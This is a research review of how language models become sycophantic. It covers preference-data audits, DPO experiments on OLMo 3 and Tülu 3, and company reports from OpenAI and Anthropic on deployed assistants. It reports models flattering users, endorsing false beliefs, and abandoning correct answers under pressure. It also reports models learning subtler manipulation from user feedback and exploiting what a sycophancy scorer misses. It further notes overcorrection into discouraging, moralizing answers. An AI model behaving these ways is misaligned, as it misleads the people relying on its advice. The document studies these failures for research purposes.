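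Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data could also encourage agreement, as preference pairs could. Yang and colleagues examined the training data behind three openly documented models. They found a direction in each model's internal activations that distinguishes answers agreeing with a user's stated opinion from answers that disagree, and measured how strongly the training examples activated it. For all three models, the chosen answers in the preference data scored higher on average than the rejected ones. But the SFT examples scored about as high as the preference data, and there were 7 to 43 times as many of them. The four highest-scoring datasets for each model were all SFT datasets.

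The measure may partly capture tone. Yang and colleagues observed that the highest-scoring datasets contained many cheerful words, such as "glad" and "fun", while the lowest-scoring ones were drier and more factual. If it does capture tone, the higher scores of chosen answers could reflect a preference for warmth, as in the study by Cheng and colleagues.

### When users judge answers to their own messages

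Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters favor agreement most when they judge answers to their own messages, because those messages usually express their own beliefs. Including users from both sides of a debate would not solve the problem, because if users on each side reward answers that agree with them, the reward model can learn to favor agreement with any opinion. A developer who checked only for political balance in the dataset would miss this.

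Shapira and colleagues did not test the conjecture, but the Meta audit fits it to some extent. Chatbot Arena voters were usually asking their own questions and sometimes defending their own conduct. The HH-RLHF crowdworkers also wrote the messages they judged, but as paid work, so they may not have held the beliefs they expressed. On invalid moral claims, the margin was +23.4 points for the voters and +3.4 for the crowdworkers. On valid factual claims, where confirming the user's belief is also accurate, the two groups barely differed. A direct test would have message writers and strangers label the same pairs. The result would also matter for product feedback, since the thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI collects from ChatGPT users come from the people who wrote the messages.

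Independent raters also make mistakes. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions, from "climate change is a hoax" to much subtler errors, and wrote prompts in which a user stated one. Five crowdworkers, none of whom was the user, then compared an answer that corrected the user with one that agreed, without being able to look anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize. The test was harder than ordinary labeling because each agreeing answer was the most convincing of 4,096 attempts. Still, a rater who cannot recognize a false belief may well reward an answer that endorses it.

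The quality of the correction matters too. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored a convincing falsehood above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained the user's error, the reward model usually scored it higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the falsehood higher 45% of the time. A developer who keeps emotional conversations therefore needs corrections good enough to outscore convincing falsehoods, as well as raters who will choose them.

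In personal conversations, independent labelers may lack relevant facts that the user knows. The user with the silent friend, for example, may know about earlier lies or broken promises that never appear in the chat. Labelers are less likely to share the user's belief, but without this context they are also more likely to reject an answer that correctly supports the user.

### How stable the labels are

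The audits treat a rater's choice as evidence of a real preference. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how firmly raters hold such preferences by adapting a psychology experiment on choice blindness, people's failure to notice that someone has switched their choice. Fifty people recruited online compared pairs of answers from HH-RLHF and explained their choices. In four trials per person, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the one the person had chosen.

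Participants noticed 9% of the 200 switches, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. Some then praised the answer they had rejected. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then justified the other answer as "specific and accurate", even though it wrongly described Lucifer as a planet.

This does not mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong. Participants made their original choices before the switch, and failing to notice it doesn't show that they would choose differently a second time. They were also judging unfamiliar text that few people have strong feelings about. In earlier experiments on moral and political attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of the switches, so raters might hold firmer preferences about the conversations that a filter for belief-laden material would remove.

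The participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56% of the time, which is a more direct sign of instability. If each pair had one generally preferred answer, that rate would mean each rater picked that answer only about two-thirds of the time.

Unlike a shared bias, random instability in raters' labels pulls reward gaps toward zero. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time, which gives a reward gap of +0.41. If a fifth of the labels then flip at random, the agreeing answer wins 56% of comparisons and the gap shrinks to +0.24. This noise weakens a useful preference for correction just as much as a harmful preference for agreement. Wu argues that much of the instability is not random, because the wording and presentation of the task push many raters in the same direction. Collecting more labels in the same way would not average out that influence.

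Wu also trained reward models on HH-RLHF after reversing some of the labels. Reversing 16% of them halved the average score difference between preferred and rejected answers in a small model. Halving the difference in a larger model, with 2 billion parameters, took 33%. With half the labels reversed, which leaves no information about preferences, the small model's scores depended more on the length of an answer. Very noisy labels on emotional conversations could therefore have much the same effect as deleting those conversations, leaving the model to rely on irrelevant features such as length.

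Reversing the preference labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score differences nearly destroyed what the models had learned, while reversing the 30% with the largest differences did much less harm. Pairs from emotional conversations may often have small score differences, since both answers can be fluent and kind and differ only in whether they accept the user's inference.

Ordinary accuracy tests are poor at revealing such errors. When Wu reversed 10% of the labels at random, the small model's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. A developer can check more directly by having a second group of raters label a sample of the emotional conversations and measuring how often the groups agree. High agreement would rule out random noise, though both groups could still share a preference for being agreed with.

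## Training experiments: whether filtering prevents sycophancy

Deleting emotional and belief-laden conversations can prevent sycophancy only if the policy would otherwise learn it from them. Two research groups tested openly documented models after each stage of training to see when they became sycophantic. Their results seem to conflict. One group found that preference training more than doubled how often a model gave up correct answers. The other found that it usually made little difference, because the models were already sycophantic.

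### A sycophantic policy from clean data

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 3 7B, whose developer has released its training data and a copy of the model from each stage of training. They gave every copy 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all the models in the study could answer correctly. After each answer, they objected with one of 11 messages, from "Are you sure?" to a demand that the model correct itself immediately. None named a different answer. The sycophancy rate was the share of correct answers that the model abandoned.

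The rate was 12% after SFT, 32% after DPO and 33% after a final stage of reinforcement learning on checkable problems. The instructions required a single decisive answer each time, so the model could not ask why the user disagreed. In an open conversation it might have given in less.

The DPO data contained about 260,000 preference pairs, and almost none of them resembled the test. Only 4% had more than one turn. Blank and colleagues searched those for users correcting the assistant and found 11 pairs that involved a factual correction. In these, the user typically asked for an update to cover something the assistant had missed. Both answers complied, and the chosen one was better.

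They also had an AI judge rate how strongly each answer in the full dataset endorsed the user's stance. When only one of the two answers endorsed the user's belief, it was the chosen answer in 11% of pairs if the belief was false, 87% if it was true, and 50% if nobody could check it, as with the belief about the silent friend. An audit for labels that reward flattery would therefore have found no problem with this dataset.

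OLMo 3 comes close to showing what happens after a very thorough filter, because its preference data contained almost no conversations in which a user objects to a correct answer. The labels on other conversations favored accuracy. DPO still made the policy much more likely to give in when users objected. It multiplied the odds of giving in by about 3.2, as a reward gap of about +1.2 would in the earlier worked example.

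### How the habit passed from one model to another

Blank and colleagues traced most of the increase to the models that wrote the answers. About half of the pairs came from delta learning, in which a strong model writes every chosen answer, a weak model writes every rejected one, and nobody compares the two. For OLMo 3, the strong model was Qwen3-32B and the weak one was Qwen3-0.6B, which is from the same family but about a fiftieth of the size.

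Call the two writers $C$ and $R$, for chosen and rejected. Given two answers without labels, the odds that $y_1$ is the chosen one are

$$\frac{P(y_1 \text{ chosen})}{P(y_2 \text{ chosen})} = \frac{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)}{p_C(y_2)\,p_R(y_1)}$$

The Bradley-Terry formula gives exactly these odds if the reward for an answer is

$$r(y) = \ln \frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}$$

A model trained with DPO thus learns to reward whatever the strong model is more likely to write than the weak one. Much of the difference between them is in quality, since the strong model makes fewer mistakes and explains things better. But the strong model also gives in to objections more often. It abandoned correct answers in 13.6% of Blank and colleagues' tests, while the weak one did so in 0.6%.

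The formula does not guarantee that a policy will learn a habit that the prompts in the data never bring out. To test whether policies do learn such habits, Blank and colleagues trained 15 policies on the same prompts with different pairs of writers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained policies' rates. The table shows six of the 15. All of them started from the SFT model, which had a sycophancy rate of 12.5%.

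| Writer of chosen answers (its own rate) | Writer of rejected answers (its own rate) | Trained policy's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 36.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (44.9%) | Llama-3.2-1B (24.2%) | 22.2% |
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 15.8% |
| OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | 0.6% |

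Llama-3.1-8B gave in far more often than Qwen3-14B, yet the policy trained on its answers gave in less, because the weaker Llama model that wrote the rejected answers also gave in often. The effect depends on how much the models that wrote the chosen and rejected answers differ in how often they give in. Ordinary SFT on the chosen answers alone raised the policy's rate only to 21%. Six other training methods that contrast chosen and rejected answers raised it to between 32% and 45%.

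For the bottom row, which is the most telling result, Blank and colleagues kept the prompts and answers of the top row and reversed every label. The policy's rate fell to 0.6%, compared with 38.1% for the original labels (35% in the paper's main text). A filter that works by topic would treat the two datasets identically. Reversing the labels is not a remedy, though, because it taught the policy to write like a much weaker model. Its accuracy on the full set of test questions dropped from 56% to 39%, partly because it often failed to give a readable answer.

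Experiments with a second model, Tülu 3 8B, confirmed that the choice of models writing the answers matters more than the choice of prompts. Tülu's developers had GPT-4-type judges pick answers from a broad pool of models, and DPO on those pairs lowered the sycophancy rate from 11% to 7%. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but had the two Qwen models write the answers, DPO raised the rate to 27%.

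### Deleting the worst examples

Blank and colleagues also tried filtering directly. They recorded how the model's internal activations on the test questions changed between SFT and DPO, then looked for preference pairs whose chosen and rejected answers differed in the same direction. These pairs were the most likely to have caused the change. Removing as many as 60,000 of them did not reduce sycophancy. In the work that introduced this method, removing 30,000 examples reduced a different unwanted behavior by 63%.

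A second method scored each pair by how much an instruction to yield to social pressure would favor the chosen answer over the rejected one. At OLMo 3's own training settings, training on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs made a policy no more sycophantic than training on 25,000 random pairs. At other settings, the difference was less than three points. Removing the high-scoring pairs did not help prevent sycophancy.

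The amount of data mattered much more than the choice of examples. Policies trained on random selections of the delta-learning pairs had these rates:

| Pairs used | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |

About 75,000 pairs were enough to match the official DPO model, which was trained on 260,000. A developer could therefore delete more than 70% of the dataset without seeing any improvement, as long as the remaining pairs came from the same two writers. A filter for emotional conversations would probably delete much less.

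### What the models had learned before preference training

Yang and colleagues tested OLMo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and a third open model, SmolLM3 3B, at every stage from pre-training to release. They used three existing tests:

- In the rebuttal test, a user disputes a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question and proposes a specific wrong one, sometimes with a fabricated citation. In half of the trials the wrong answer comes before the question instead.
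- In the opinion test, a user describes their background and views, then asks a question about politics, philosophy or language research. A model that ignored the user's views would side with them about 50% of the time.
- The advice test uses the measures of social sycophancy from Cheng and colleagues, including emotional validation and acceptance of the user's framing.

| Test | Model | Pre-trained | After SFT | After preference training | Released |
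|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttal | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Rebuttal | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Rebuttal | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
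| Advice | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Advice | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

The SFT model scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained model in all nine comparisons. Preference training raised the score in four of them, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The largest late increase, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on opinions, came from the reinforcement learning that followed preference training.

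The 92% figure slightly understates the effect of preference training, because only the excess over 50% on the opinion test suggests sycophancy. For Tülu 3, that excess grew from 34.8 to 42.0 points during DPO, so the SFT model already had 83% of the final excess. Yang and colleagues also point out that much of the SFT data came from advanced models that had themselves been through preference training. Some of the apparent effect of SFT may therefore have started in another company's preference data. In either case, a developer who filters only their own preference data acts too late to prevent the sycophancy already present after SFT.

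#### Warmer answers that question the user more

The averages on the advice test do not show a change that matters for emotional conversations. One part of the test uses 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had blamed the writer in all of these posts. OLMo 3 validated the writer's feelings in 74% of its answers after SFT and 88% after DPO. Over the same step, the share of answers that accepted the writer's framing fell from 88% to 71%, not far from the 65% for human replies. Yang and colleagues' overall score leaves out framing on these posts, so it includes the rise in validation but misses this drop.

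In the friend conversation, an answer that became warmer and more willing to question the betrayal theory would be an improvement. But OLMo 3's judgment did not improve in every respect. When it had to reply with only a verdict, it sided with the writer against the readers in 88% of cases before DPO and 91% after. Tülu 3 accepted the writer's framing almost as often after DPO (91%) as before (92%), so the improvement in OLMo 3 is not a general effect of preference training. Nobody has established which preference pairs caused the improvement. If they included personal conversations, a filter would have removed useful data.

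### Two kinds of giving in

Blank and colleagues report a rise of 19 points during DPO on OLMo 3, while Yang and colleagues' rebuttal test shows a rise of three. The main difference between the tests is that Yang and colleagues' rebuttals always named a wrong answer. The results can be compared because Blank and colleagues also tested six extra messages that named a wrong answer, which they report in an appendix.

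| Model and preference data | Type of objection | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, official pairs | No alternative named (Blank and colleagues) | 12.5% | 31.6% |
| OLMo 3, official pairs | Wrong answer named (Blank and colleagues) | 97.5% | 96.7% |
| OLMo 3, official pairs | Wrong answer named (Yang and colleagues) | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Tülu 3, official pairs | No alternative named (Blank and colleagues) | 11.4% | 7.0% |
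| Tülu 3, official pairs | Wrong answer named (Blank and colleagues) | 71.4% | 61.2% |
| Tülu 3, official pairs | Wrong answer named (Yang and colleagues) | 50.9% | 45.1% |
| Tülu 3, answers by the two Qwen models | No alternative named (Blank and colleagues) | 11.4% | 27.0% |
| Tülu 3, answers by the two Qwen models | Wrong answer named (Blank and colleagues) | 71.4% | 59.7% |

The two groups agree about Tülu 3, which became less sycophantic on both kinds of objection during its official DPO stage. They also agree about OLMo 3 when each kind of objection is considered separately. By the end of SFT, OLMo 3 already gave in nearly every time Blank and colleagues named a wrong answer, so DPO could barely raise that rate.

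The rate's limited room to rise cannot explain the whole difference. If DPO had also multiplied the odds by 3.2 in Yang and colleagues' test, the rate would have risen from 60.5% to about 83%. The last two rows of the table suggest a better explanation, because the same training made Tülu 3 give in more to bare objections but less when the user named a wrong answer. These are separate habits, and the two Qwen models differ mainly in the first. Qwen3-32B gave in to bare objections over 20 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, but when the user named a wrong answer the rates were 54% and 59%. Because the two Qwen models differed so little on named answers, the policy could learn little about them from their responses. This explanation is incomplete, since reversing the labels also lowered OLMo 3's rate for named answers, from 97.5% to 81.7%.

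Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found a similar split in 13 checkpoints from five model lineages. When the prompt itself contained a claim such as "I think the answer is B", every pre-trained model shifted toward that answer. When the user simply objected to their answer, the pre-trained models they could test mostly kept it, while every model with further training gave in more often. SFT was enough to cause this increase. DPO then made giving in less common in Tülu 3 but more common in OLMo 2, the predecessor of the model in dispute.

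Yao and colleagues caution that any of these rates can be lower because the model is stubborn, in which case it will also resist users who are right. A model changes its answer only if the pressure outweighs its initial confidence, and training after the SFT stage often makes models more confident.

#### A third result on the same model

A larger study, *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026), tested 741 saved models from 30 lines of development on short accounts of moral choices. Huang and Cai wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, then compared how the models responded when the user disagreed with how they responded to a neutral message. Most of the models already gave in before SFT, and later training raised or lowered the rate of giving in by a median of 11 percentage points.

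In OLMo 3 7B, the effect of a stated opposing opinion rose from 24 to 59 points late in pre-training, within 2,000 steps of the developers adding instruction-style data. The later training stages that produced the version Blank and colleagues studied lowered the rate slightly. This does not necessarily contradict the rise during DPO, because Huang and Cai compare the released model with the pre-trained one, use moral verdicts instead of facts, and make the model defend an answer it did not choose. But it means the increase from 12% to 32% describes one behavior under one test, and may not carry over to a conversation about a friend.

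Huang and Cai also recorded which questions each model gave in on. For models that went through SFT and DPO, pre-training predicted little of this pattern, while the model saved after DPO usually predicted most of it. Preference training can therefore change which questions a model gives in on, even if its average rate of giving in stays the same.

### When user ratings are the source

None of these experiments removed opinionated or emotional conversations and then measured sycophancy. The two main studies used models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, DPO or closely related methods, and preference pairs made mostly by AI models. Neither group trained a separate reward model on user feedback, filtered or not. Their results therefore weaken the case for filtering more in some settings than in others.

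The case for filtering is weakest when a developer builds preference pairs from the answers of a strong model and a weak one. The two models differ on every topic, so removing one topic leaves their differences on the others in the data. Blank and colleagues suggest using models that are about equally sycophantic, or having a judge select answers from a large pool of models. The same concern probably applies to a separate reward model trained on such pairs, and it may apply to public voting. If voters favor stronger models' answers to coding questions, and those models also give in to users more often, training on the coding votes could teach sycophancy even if the data contains no emotional conversations.

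Even a perfect filter can prevent only the sycophancy that preference training adds. In Yang and colleagues' nine comparisons, preference training added about four points in four cases and nothing in the other five. Human ratings could add more than these mostly AI-made pairs did.

The case for filtering is strongest when one model writes both answers and its users choose between them. Preference training then can't pass on a difference in sycophancy between two models, so it can teach sycophancy only through the users' choices. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the agreement bias in human labels was weak overall and concentrated in particular kinds of claims, so deletion could in principle remove it. Blank and colleagues' failed filters are not evidence against this, because they targeted a few bad examples in a dataset where nearly every pair contributed a little to the sycophancy.

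Removing bad feedback may only change the form sycophancy takes. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) found that filtering out conversations in which users had rewarded problematic answers worked poorly and sometimes led the model to manipulate users more subtly.

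## What companies have reported from deployed assistants

OpenAI and Anthropic can study millions of real conversations, and both have published some of what they found. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots, notes that apart from a few such company reports, little is clear about how chatbots behave at this scale. The reports are observations without controls. A company changes many things between versions of an assistant and doesn't release a second version with only one of the changes for comparison.

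The reports don't test deletion either, although both companies filter their training data. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes classifiers that help keep out "harmful or sensitive content", such as sexual material involving minors. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists classification among its filtering methods and says crowdworkers still help improve its models by selecting preferred answers. Neither description links the filters to preference data or emotional conversations.

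### User ratings as a reward

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On the night of April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before every conversation. The next day it began restoring the previous version.

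OpenAI explained the failure a few days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). During reinforcement learning, the company combines several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with fresher data and changes to the model's memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the user ratings had probably amplified the shift.

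A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that on conversations with mistaken users, the primary signal has a reward gap of −0.6 and the ratings have a gap of +0.8. Under the rule from the earlier worked example, training on the primary signal alone lowers a policy's agreement rate from 30% to 19%. If the developer weights the two signals equally, the combined gap is +0.1 and the policy agrees 32% of the time, although the primary signal hasn't changed.

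Suppose the developer had removed emotional conversations from the primary signal's training data, and its scores on those conversations happened to have a gap of 0. The combined gap would be +0.4, and the policy would agree 39% of the time, because a reward model that is neutral on the removed conversations can't offset another signal that favors agreement.

It is unclear how new the use of ratings was. In its earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI described thumbs ratings as an ordinary part of how it teaches its models and said it had focused too much on short-term feedback this time. Willison, who blogs about software and AI, was surprised to read in the later post that the ratings had apparently never influenced the model in this way before. Both posts could be accurate if OpenAI had previously used the ratings less directly.

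#### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

None of the tests OpenAI required before release measured sycophancy. The company had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not part of the release process. Its safety tests did include questions about suicide and health, but the tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. Someone asking whether to cut off a friend who has gone silent is not malicious and usually not in crisis. OpenAI acknowledged that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice and that "this wasn't a primary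 focus" at the time.

The live comparison was also a weak check on this change, because OpenAI's measures in such comparisons include thumbs ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward was based on. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its advice is good.

OpenAI used its users' ratings as they came, and nothing in its account suggests that a filter caused the problem. The episode is therefore evidence about keeping conversations with their original labels. It fits the audits of public preference data, where people judging answers to their own messages often favored agreement. But it's impossible to tell from the episode how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI introduced several changes together and then withdrew them together.

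Filtering out a conversation type can create the same blind spot. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behavior problems, even when the evidence is only qualitative. It also said it would give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. That may help with flattery that people tire of, but a user who wrongly cut off a friend on ChatGPT's advice could stay satisfied with it for a long time.

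### A sycophancy score as a reward

OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, to be less sycophantic. It took conversations representative of real use, scored the model's answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score was 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, 0.052 for the fast version of GPT-5 and 0.040 for the version that reasons before answering. In early tests on live traffic, sycophantic answers were less common from the fast version than from GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

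A developer could use this approach without changing the preference data, whether or not that data includes emotional conversations. The extra signal measures agreement, which the preference labels either don't capture or get wrong. How well the approach works depends on the scoring, because a model trained to lower a score will usually do so partly by improving its answers and partly by exploiting whatever the scoring misses.

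An overall sycophancy score can miss serious problems in particular conversations. In October 2025, OpenAI introduced tests for emotional reliance on ChatGPT and for users showing signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, and ran them on the default ChatGPT model from August. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), 51% of that model's answers were acceptable on the emotional-reliance test and 27% on the mental-health test. It scored 87% and 81% on two existing self-harm tests.

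The model did much better on the subject that OpenAI had been testing. The gap may come partly from the tests, since OpenAI built the new ones around cases that its existing models handled badly. But the older tests were also deliberately difficult, so the low scores on the new tests probably also reflect a lack of attention to these conversations before August.

### Judgments from clinicians

OpenAI responded by involving experts in exactly the kinds of conversation that a cautious developer might delete. For the work described in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners wrote ideal answers, rated the models' answers or advised on the approach. The company updated ChatGPT's default model on October 3. Its results use three different measures:

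| Type of conversation | Share of weekly users | Drop in unacceptable answers in live traffic, compared with August | Drop in undesired answers as rated by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Acceptable answers on difficult automated tests, August to October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
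| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | about 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

The automated tests show the largest gains, but the clinicians' ratings are better evidence. OpenAI trained and graded the model with the same guides to good and bad answers, so it should score well on those tests. The clinicians compared more than 1,800 answers on difficult cases and still found many of the new model's answers undesirable. Their baseline was GPT-4o, while the automated tests used the August model, so the two sets of percentages can't be compared directly.

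Pairs of clinicians agreed on whether an answer was desirable 71 to 77% of the time. If every answer had one correct rating and the clinicians made independent mistakes, each would be right about 82 to 87% of the time. A reward model trained on labels that accurate would still learn which answers to favor. But if the clinicians disagreed because they follow different schools of thought, a reward model would learn the view of whichever group supplied more labels.

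One of OpenAI's example answers separates a user's feelings from their beliefs, a distinction that ordinary raters tend to miss. A frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones. The assistant takes the fear seriously, says plainly that no aircraft can do this, and asks whether the user would feel able to talk to a professional or a trusted friend. The same approach would help the user with the silent friend, although that user isn't ill.

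OpenAI's work resembles targeted relabeling, but the company didn't say how much of it involved preference labels. It could have used the clinicians' ideal answers for SFT and their ratings mainly for testing. OpenAI also expanded access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks and sent sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. Some of these changes may have contributed to the improvement in live traffic. The update doesn't appear to have hurt performance much elsewhere. Accuracy on a test of short factual questions fell from 46% to 44%.

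### How often people ask for personal guidance

The conversations in OpenAI's table are rare, though with 500 million weekly users even 0.15% would be 750,000 people. Ordinary personal advice is far more common. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 from distinct users. In about 38,000 of these, or 6%, the user asked what they should do in their own life. Of those 38,000, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% about careers, 12% about relationships and 11% about personal finance.

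The amount of data a filter removes depends heavily on its scope. OpenAI estimates that between 0.01% and 0.05% of messages show signs of each of the three kinds of crisis, so a filter limited to them would remove very little. A filter for all personal guidance would remove about one conversation in 17 if the training data resembled Claude's traffic. Most of those conversations would be about jobs, health or money, and there is often plenty of evidence about what good advice on these subjects looks like.

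#### Where Claude agreed too readily

A Claude model graded whether the assistant was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

Relationships produced the largest number of sycophantic conversations, because people ask about them more often than about spirituality. Anthropic's percentages imply that relationships accounted for about a third of all sycophantic guidance conversations, and that the rate on all other subjects combined was about 7%. A developer would therefore have much less reason to distrust the assistant on most other kinds of personal advice than on relationships.

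Claude often failed by agreeing outright that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. It also helped people read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because they had asked it to.

The 38% for spirituality is harder to interpret, because a grader that rewards pushing back may count an answer as sycophantic merely for accepting a user's faith as the starting point for advice. Anthropic's researchers checked a small number of the grader's judgments by hand, using conversations users had given them permission to read, but this check can't show what a good answer about faith should be.

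#### The effect of pushback

Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of those where the user didn't. Users pushed back in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% on other subjects. Anthropic suggests that Claude's training to be helpful and empathetic makes it harder to stay neutral under pressure, especially when it has only one side of the story.

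Pushback alone can't explain much of the problem with relationships. If it raised the rate from 9% to 18% on every subject, the additional pushback would add only about half a percentage point to the rate for relationships, but the actual difference is about 18 points. Pushback may have a much stronger effect in these conversations, or Claude may often agree with a one-sided story from the start. The user would then have nothing to object to, and the conversation would count as one without pushback. Training a model only to stand firm under pressure would miss such cases.

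### Training on synthetic relationship conversations

Anthropic used these findings to train Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. Its researchers identified how people pushed back, such as by criticizing Claude's first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail, and built synthetic conversations around these behaviors. In a synthetic version of the friend conversation, the user might reject the suggestion to ask what happened and list every slight of the past year. Claude wrote two answers to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed Anthropic's constitution, the company's written description of how Claude should behave.

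This is close to targeted relabeling, because it covers the difficult conversation type with judgments made under an explicit standard. The conversations were new, so Anthropic did not need to relabel old ones or show users' private messages to raters. The grades depended on one Claude model's reading of the constitution rather than on whether a user felt supported, and a mistake in that reading could affect thousands of grades in the same way.

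To test the result, Anthropic had the new models continue real conversations, shared by users through a feedback button, in which earlier models had been sycophantic. Continuing such a conversation is harder than starting afresh because a model reads the earlier turns as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. On relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Both new models also improved on personal guidance as a whole.

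Anthropic acknowledges it can't say how much of this came from the synthetic conversations, because many things change between model generations. The choice of test conversations may also have favored the new models. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so if some of the recorded failures came from Opus 4.6, the test would make that model look worse than a new one of equal quality.

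The improvement in other domains has two plausible explanations. Training on conversations about relationships may have taught the models a habit that carried over to careers and health. If so, a developer might need good examples from only some types of emotional conversation. Alternatively, the new models may have become less sycophantic for unrelated reasons, which probably also explain part of the gain on relationships. Comparing Opus 4.7 with a version trained without the synthetic conversations would distinguish the two. Spirituality would be a particularly good test of carryover, since it had the highest rate of sycophancy and Anthropic didn't target it.

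### The cost of correcting too much

Training an assistant to resist its users can make it unpleasant or unhelpful. In an earlier report on its Claude 4.5 models, Anthropic described a similar test in which the models continued a broad set of old conversations. Haiku 4.5 changed course appropriately in 37% of them, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Opus 4.5 in 10%. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, and its testers found this could feel excessive. Anthropic reduced the tendency in Opus and thinks this probably explains the lower score.

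Anthropic did not limit the set to conversations that had gone wrong, so some may have had nothing to correct, and these percentages are not success rates in the usual sense. In a different test, one Claude model played a user over dozens of exchanges and another graded the conversation. All three models scored 70 to 85% lower on sycophancy than Opus 4.1. A model can therefore avoid becoming sycophantic and still have trouble correcting course in a conversation that is already sycophantic.

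The same trade-off may have appeared in June 2026. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" answers, meaning discouraging, dismissive or moralizing ones. Here too, nobody has shown that one change caused the other, but targeted relabeling carries the same risk of overcorrection.

Improvement in one kind of emotional conversation doesn't guarantee improvement in another. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, also in June 2026, it found that the model had got worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. It dealt with most of the problem by changing the system prompt. OpenAI's first repair of GPT-4o was also a system prompt change, but the company considers such changes less effective than further training.

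### What the newer tests measure

OpenAI now tests its models on much longer emotional conversations. *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card published in August, describes tests in which simulated users with difficult problems talked to the model at length and a grader checked every answer. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers complied with OpenAI's policies 98% of the time on mental health, 96% on emotional reliance and 90% on self-harm. The self-harm result was significantly worse than the previous model's 97%, but OpenAI saw no increase in bad answers when it tried the model on live traffic. It released the model and said it would investigate the discrepancy.

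OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes tests in which the model has to infer from the whole conversation that the user may be in danger, because no single message reveals it. Astra did better on these tests than its predecessors. OpenAI also tested for excessive caution and found Astra less likely to refuse harmless requests or add judgmental warnings.

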